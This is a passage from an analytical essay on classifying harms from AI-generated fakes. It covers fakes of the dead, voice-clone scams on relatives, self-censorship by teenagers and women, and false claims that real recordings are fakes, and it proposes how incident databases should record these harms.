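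Coders can solve this without settling what privacy is. They can write and publish a rule for their own study, have two people apply it, and report kappa for that decision too. They should also read a sample of what they excluded, as Lee and colleagues did. For fakes of real people, the rule might include any incident in which AI produced a picture, recording or false statement about an identifiable person without that person's consent. It would include all three cases and exclude the CNN headline, which is false but not about any person.

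## Harms to the dead, to deceived people and to groups

Lawyers who use the privacy torts and people who classify harms with Solove's taxonomy both start with the living person a fake depicts. Fakes also hurt other people, such as the family of a dead man shown in one, a grandmother who believes a cloned voice, or a girl who deletes her photographs in case someone alters them.

### The dead

In the autumn of 2025, users of Sora, OpenAI's video app, made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and saying racist things (WBHM, *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*). His daughter, Bernice King, complained that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way (Gutierrez, 2025). On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was blocking videos of him.

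King's family could not have won this with a privacy tort. *A Privacy Torts Solution to Postmortem Deepfakes* (2022), a student article in the Washington University Law Review, explains that the torts compensate for mental and emotional injury, which only a living person can suffer. Relatives cannot sue on the dead person's behalf or to restore that person's reputation, even if the fake leaves them distraught. The right of publicity can outlast its holder because it is a form of property, but only in some states and for a limited time.

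If the colleague in Case A had died before the man made the nude, her parents would have almost no grounds to sue, however many people saw it. But the heirs of the narrator in Case B could sue the mattress advertiser in several states.

The student article argues for a new exception that would protect the memory of the dead, because a person's legacy is part of their identity and the dead cannot answer a falsehood. P'ng, in *The Resurrection Will Not Be Televised*, notes that American law already protects the dignity of the dead through rules on the treatment of human remains, pictures of dead bodies and protests at funerals. Those rules are generally accepted even though the dead have no feelings.

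It is hard to say whose injury a new right covering the dead would redress. *Road Runner*, a 2021 documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain, used AI to make his voice read an email that he had written but never spoken. The director said that Bourdain's loved ones had given their blessing, but Bourdain's ex-wife publicly denied that she had. A judge would have to guess what Bourdain would have wanted if the right protected him, or decide whose views count if it protected the people who loved him.

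There is also a good case for limiting families' control over depictions of the dead. In its statement on King, quoted in CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but concluded that families should have the final say. A family with a veto could block critical dramas as well as insults. It could also block the MIT researchers' video showing Richard Nixon delivering the speech his staff had prepared in case the first moon landing failed.

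P'ng would give relatives a reformed appropriation claim against people who make or spread fakes of the dead. Because heirs can also exploit the dead, P'ng would presume that the right to exploit a replica does not pass to the estate, though a living person could still license one in advance. Under these rules, King's children could sue over the grocery store video but could not sell a replica of their father to an advertiser unless he had arranged for it. This seems better than the present publicity statutes, which mostly let heirs sell rights that the dead person never offered to sell.

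P'ng's rules are less helpful when a family's purpose is political. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, whom a gunman killed at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, commissioned a video in which he urges people to vote for gun control. He had approved none of the words, but few people would want a court to stop his parents. A right that covered only realistic and highly offensive fakes would not cover this video or the Nixon one, but it would still cover the worst videos of King.

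For now, companies make most of these decisions. During the dispute over King, OpenAI let Sora users depict celebrities only if they were dead, according to the University of Miami Law Review's *Forgiveness Before Permission*. The company then allowed estates to opt out. King's estate knew about the videos and, unlike most bereaved families, could get the company's attention.

### People whom a fake deceives

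Suppose scammers copy a student's voice from videos he has posted. They call his grandmother and use the cloned voice to tell her that he has been arrested for drunk driving and needs $9,000 for bail. She pays. No privacy tort fits her loss because she appears in no picture or recording. But the callers committed fraud, because they knowingly lied to get her money and she lost it by relying on the lie. Fraud is a crime and also a ground for a lawsuit, though she will have difficulty finding the callers.

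The student has lost no money. He cannot claim intrusion or disclosure, because the scammers used public videos and revealed nothing true about him. False light fails because only one person heard the call. He could technically claim defamation, since the callers told someone that he had committed a crime and she believed them, but she probably stopped believing it when she next spoke to him.

Appropriation is his best claim, since the scammers needed his voice in particular to fool his grandmother. He would still have to persuade a court that "name or likeness" includes a voice and that he deserves more than token damages. He would say he was injured because he cannot control who speaks as him and because his grandmother may hang up the next time he really needs help.

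#### What the official figures separate out

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first to total those that mention AI. There were 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Only one of its figures comes close to isolating scams that clone private people's voices. Victims reported losing more than $5 million, less than one percent of the AI total, to "distress" scams, in which callers imitate a relative in trouble.

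Cloned voices also account for an unknown share of other losses. Businesses lost more than $30 million to AI-assisted schemes in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier and ask for a payment, but many of those criminals only used a chatbot to write emails. Investment scams account for $632 million. Some use fake videos of celebrities or chief executives recommending an investment. A celebrity copied in this way has much the same claim as the narrator in Case B, because the scammers are using a false endorsement to sell something.

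These figures count only complaints that mention AI. They miss victims who never suspected a clone, and the FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. They may also include complaints in which nobody was imitated, such as one from a person who bought a worthless "AI trading" program.

The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, reports that people lost $3.5 billion to imposters of every kind in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. In April 2025, Congress's auditors at the GAO recommended that the government develop a single estimate of scam losses and a definition of scams. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

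The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings to combat* (2025) reports that scammers in Hong Kong took HK$145 million, about US$19 million, by using a deepfake to pose as the victim's acquaintance. This one theft was more than three times the FBI's figure for distress scams across the United States. The Bangkok Post's *Hong Kongers lose B870m to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used* attributes what appears to be the same theft to voice cloning, so two coders working from different newspapers might classify it differently.

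### People who withdraw

Some people change their behavior because they fear that someone will make a fake of them, even if nobody has. In Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*, two-thirds of the American teenagers surveyed were worried that someone might depict them in AI-generated sexual content, girls more than boys. Many of the worried teenagers had made their accounts private or posted fewer photographs of themselves, and nearly one in ten had deleted an account.

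These teenagers are giving up posting pictures, an ordinary part of teenage life, because of what other people might do. Some of this may be sensible caution, since a private account is weak protection against a classmate who already follows it.

The evidence about women in public life is broader but less specific to deepfakes. UN Women's *Tipping point* surveyed 641 women in 119 countries who work as journalists, activists, human rights defenders or public communicators. According to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026), 41 percent censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse. Among journalists and media workers the share was 45 percent, 1.5 times the 2020 share, according to UN Women's *The goal is silence* (2026).

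Only 6 percent of the women said they had been victims of deepfakes. UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists report online violence* puts the share who had experienced any AI-assisted abuse, including manipulated content, at close to one in four. So most of the women who censored themselves had not appeared in a deepfake. They may have been reacting to threats and insults, or to what had happened to colleagues. The percentages can't show how much of the self-censorship was caused by deepfakes. Women who had been abused may also have been more likely to answer a survey about it.

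A lawsuit would address almost none of this harm. A girl who deletes her account has no one to sue, because nobody has used her face. She cannot rely on a classmate's claim, and fear of a picture that doesn't exist is unlikely to count as a concrete injury in federal court after *TransUnion*. If the classmate sues over a real fake and wins, the court will compensate her for her own distress, not for the effect on the forty other girls who stopped posting. A class action wouldn't help, since it combines the claims of people who each already have a claim.

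The closest legal category is public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The women suing over Grok included such a claim. But a court would have to accept that taking part in online life without sexual harassment is a shared right, and decide how much of the withdrawal from online life one company had caused. Solove's taxonomy has no obvious place for a girl who deletes her account, because nobody has collected, used or released anything about her. Citron and Solove's injury types come closer, since her choices have narrowed and the burden falls more heavily on girls, but those types describe the results of a privacy violation, and she has not suffered one.

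### Real recordings that people deny

People can also use the existence of convincing fakes as an excuse to dismiss real evidence. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of the large crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) uses this example to show that deepfakes can shape the news even when no deepfake is involved. Lawyers call this tactic the "deepfake defense" when it is used in court.

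Falsely calling a recording fake can injure a particular person. If a tenant records her landlord threatening her, and he tells the neighbours that she made the recording with AI, he has falsely accused her of forging evidence, and she may be able to sue him for defamation. But no claim covers the wider damage, which is that her neighbours become less willing to believe the next genuine recording.

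The philosopher Regina Rini argues that recordings act as a backstop for what people tell one another. Others can use them to check a speaker's account, and speakers have a reason to be truthful in case a recording turns up. Rini thinks recordings can do this because viewers seem to see the event for themselves, without having to trust whoever held the camera. Once viewers know that deepfakes exist, they do have to trust that person, and a video becomes another piece of testimony.

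Habgood-Coote replies in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that viewers never relied on their eyes alone. Someone reading a thermometer depends on the people who designed and maintained it, and someone who believes a news photograph depends on a profession that punishes manipulation. That is why people kept trusting news photographs after digital editing became easy. On this view, passing off a deepfake as real breaks the same rules as slowing down a clip or presenting it out of context. More fakes make recordings less reliable, but recordings remain the same kind of evidence. Habgood-Coote adds that manipulated recordings have been common throughout the history of photography, and that the search for detection software distracts from the social problem of enforcing good rules.

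The argument is convincing for newspapers and broadcasters. It helps the tenant much less, because no profession stands behind a clip on her phone.

Diamantis and colleagues argue that even if fakes become indistinguishable from genuine recordings in every respect, courts will cope as they did with lying witnesses and doctored photographs. They expect opposing lawyers to test each recording against its context, such as who made it and what else happened that day. The tenant could therefore support her clip with the messages she sent that evening. Outside court, nobody cross-examines the landlord, and the prediction that the public will get better at judging recordings is only a hope so far.

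Experiments on detection point to a different weakness. The student article on the dead cites one in which people distinguished real faces from generated ones no better than chance. It cites another, by Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in which people could not reliably spot deepfake videos, tended to think they were genuine and overestimated their own ability to detect them. If viewers mostly err towards belief, a liar has less doubt to exploit than people fear. But no politician told those participants that a particular video was fake, and the technology has improved a great deal since.

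### Logging harms that fit no category

A coder who records only the depicted person will miss most of these harms. The FBI's complaint data show a good way to avoid this. Each complaint gets one crime type, or "Other" if none fits, and analysts add "AI Related" as a separate descriptor. A cloned-voice call therefore still counts as a confidence scam, and anyone interested in AI can find it without a separate crime type. The pitfall is that the crime types listed for AI-related complaints add up to only 13,496, about 8,900 short of the total, so the breakdown omits more than a third of the complaints.

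An incident database can keep a separate row for each person harmed, with a shared number for rows from the same incident. Each row needs the person's relation to the fake (depicted, deceived, relative or bystander), the injury, any loss, and a category or the words "no category". Researchers can then count incidents and people harmed separately.

| Event | Entry for the person depicted | Entry for others |
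|---|---|---|
| Sora video of King stealing | Appropriation and distortion, marked "deceased" | His daughter: distress, no category |
| Cloned call from the student | Appropriation and distortion | His grandmother: deceived, $9,000, fraud |
| A real rally photograph called fake | None; mark the photograph "genuine, denied" | Harris: distortion, because the claim was false |
| Teenagers deleting accounts | None | A survey entry, outside the incident count |

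The earlier rule for choosing incidents needs two changes. It depends on consent, which a dead person cannot give, so the coder should record whether the person agreed while alive and who approved the fake after their death. The rule would also exclude the rally photograph, because AI did not make it. The coder should flag false claims that a genuine recording is AI-made and count them separately, so that they don't inflate the number of fakes.

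Withdrawal doesn't belong in the incident count because it has no date and no single victim. It can go in a linked table of survey results that gives the population, year, exact question and percentage. The question's wording is essential because "abuse" in UN Women's question covers far more than fakes.

Every "no category" row should include a sentence or two describing what happened in plain words. Coders can reread those rows once a year and create a category for any complaint that keeps appearing, as Lee and colleagues did with physiognomy. They can then use the descriptions to apply the new category to old cases. The FBI has no comparable figures for AI-related complaints from 2023 or 2024 because it did not use that descriptor in those years.
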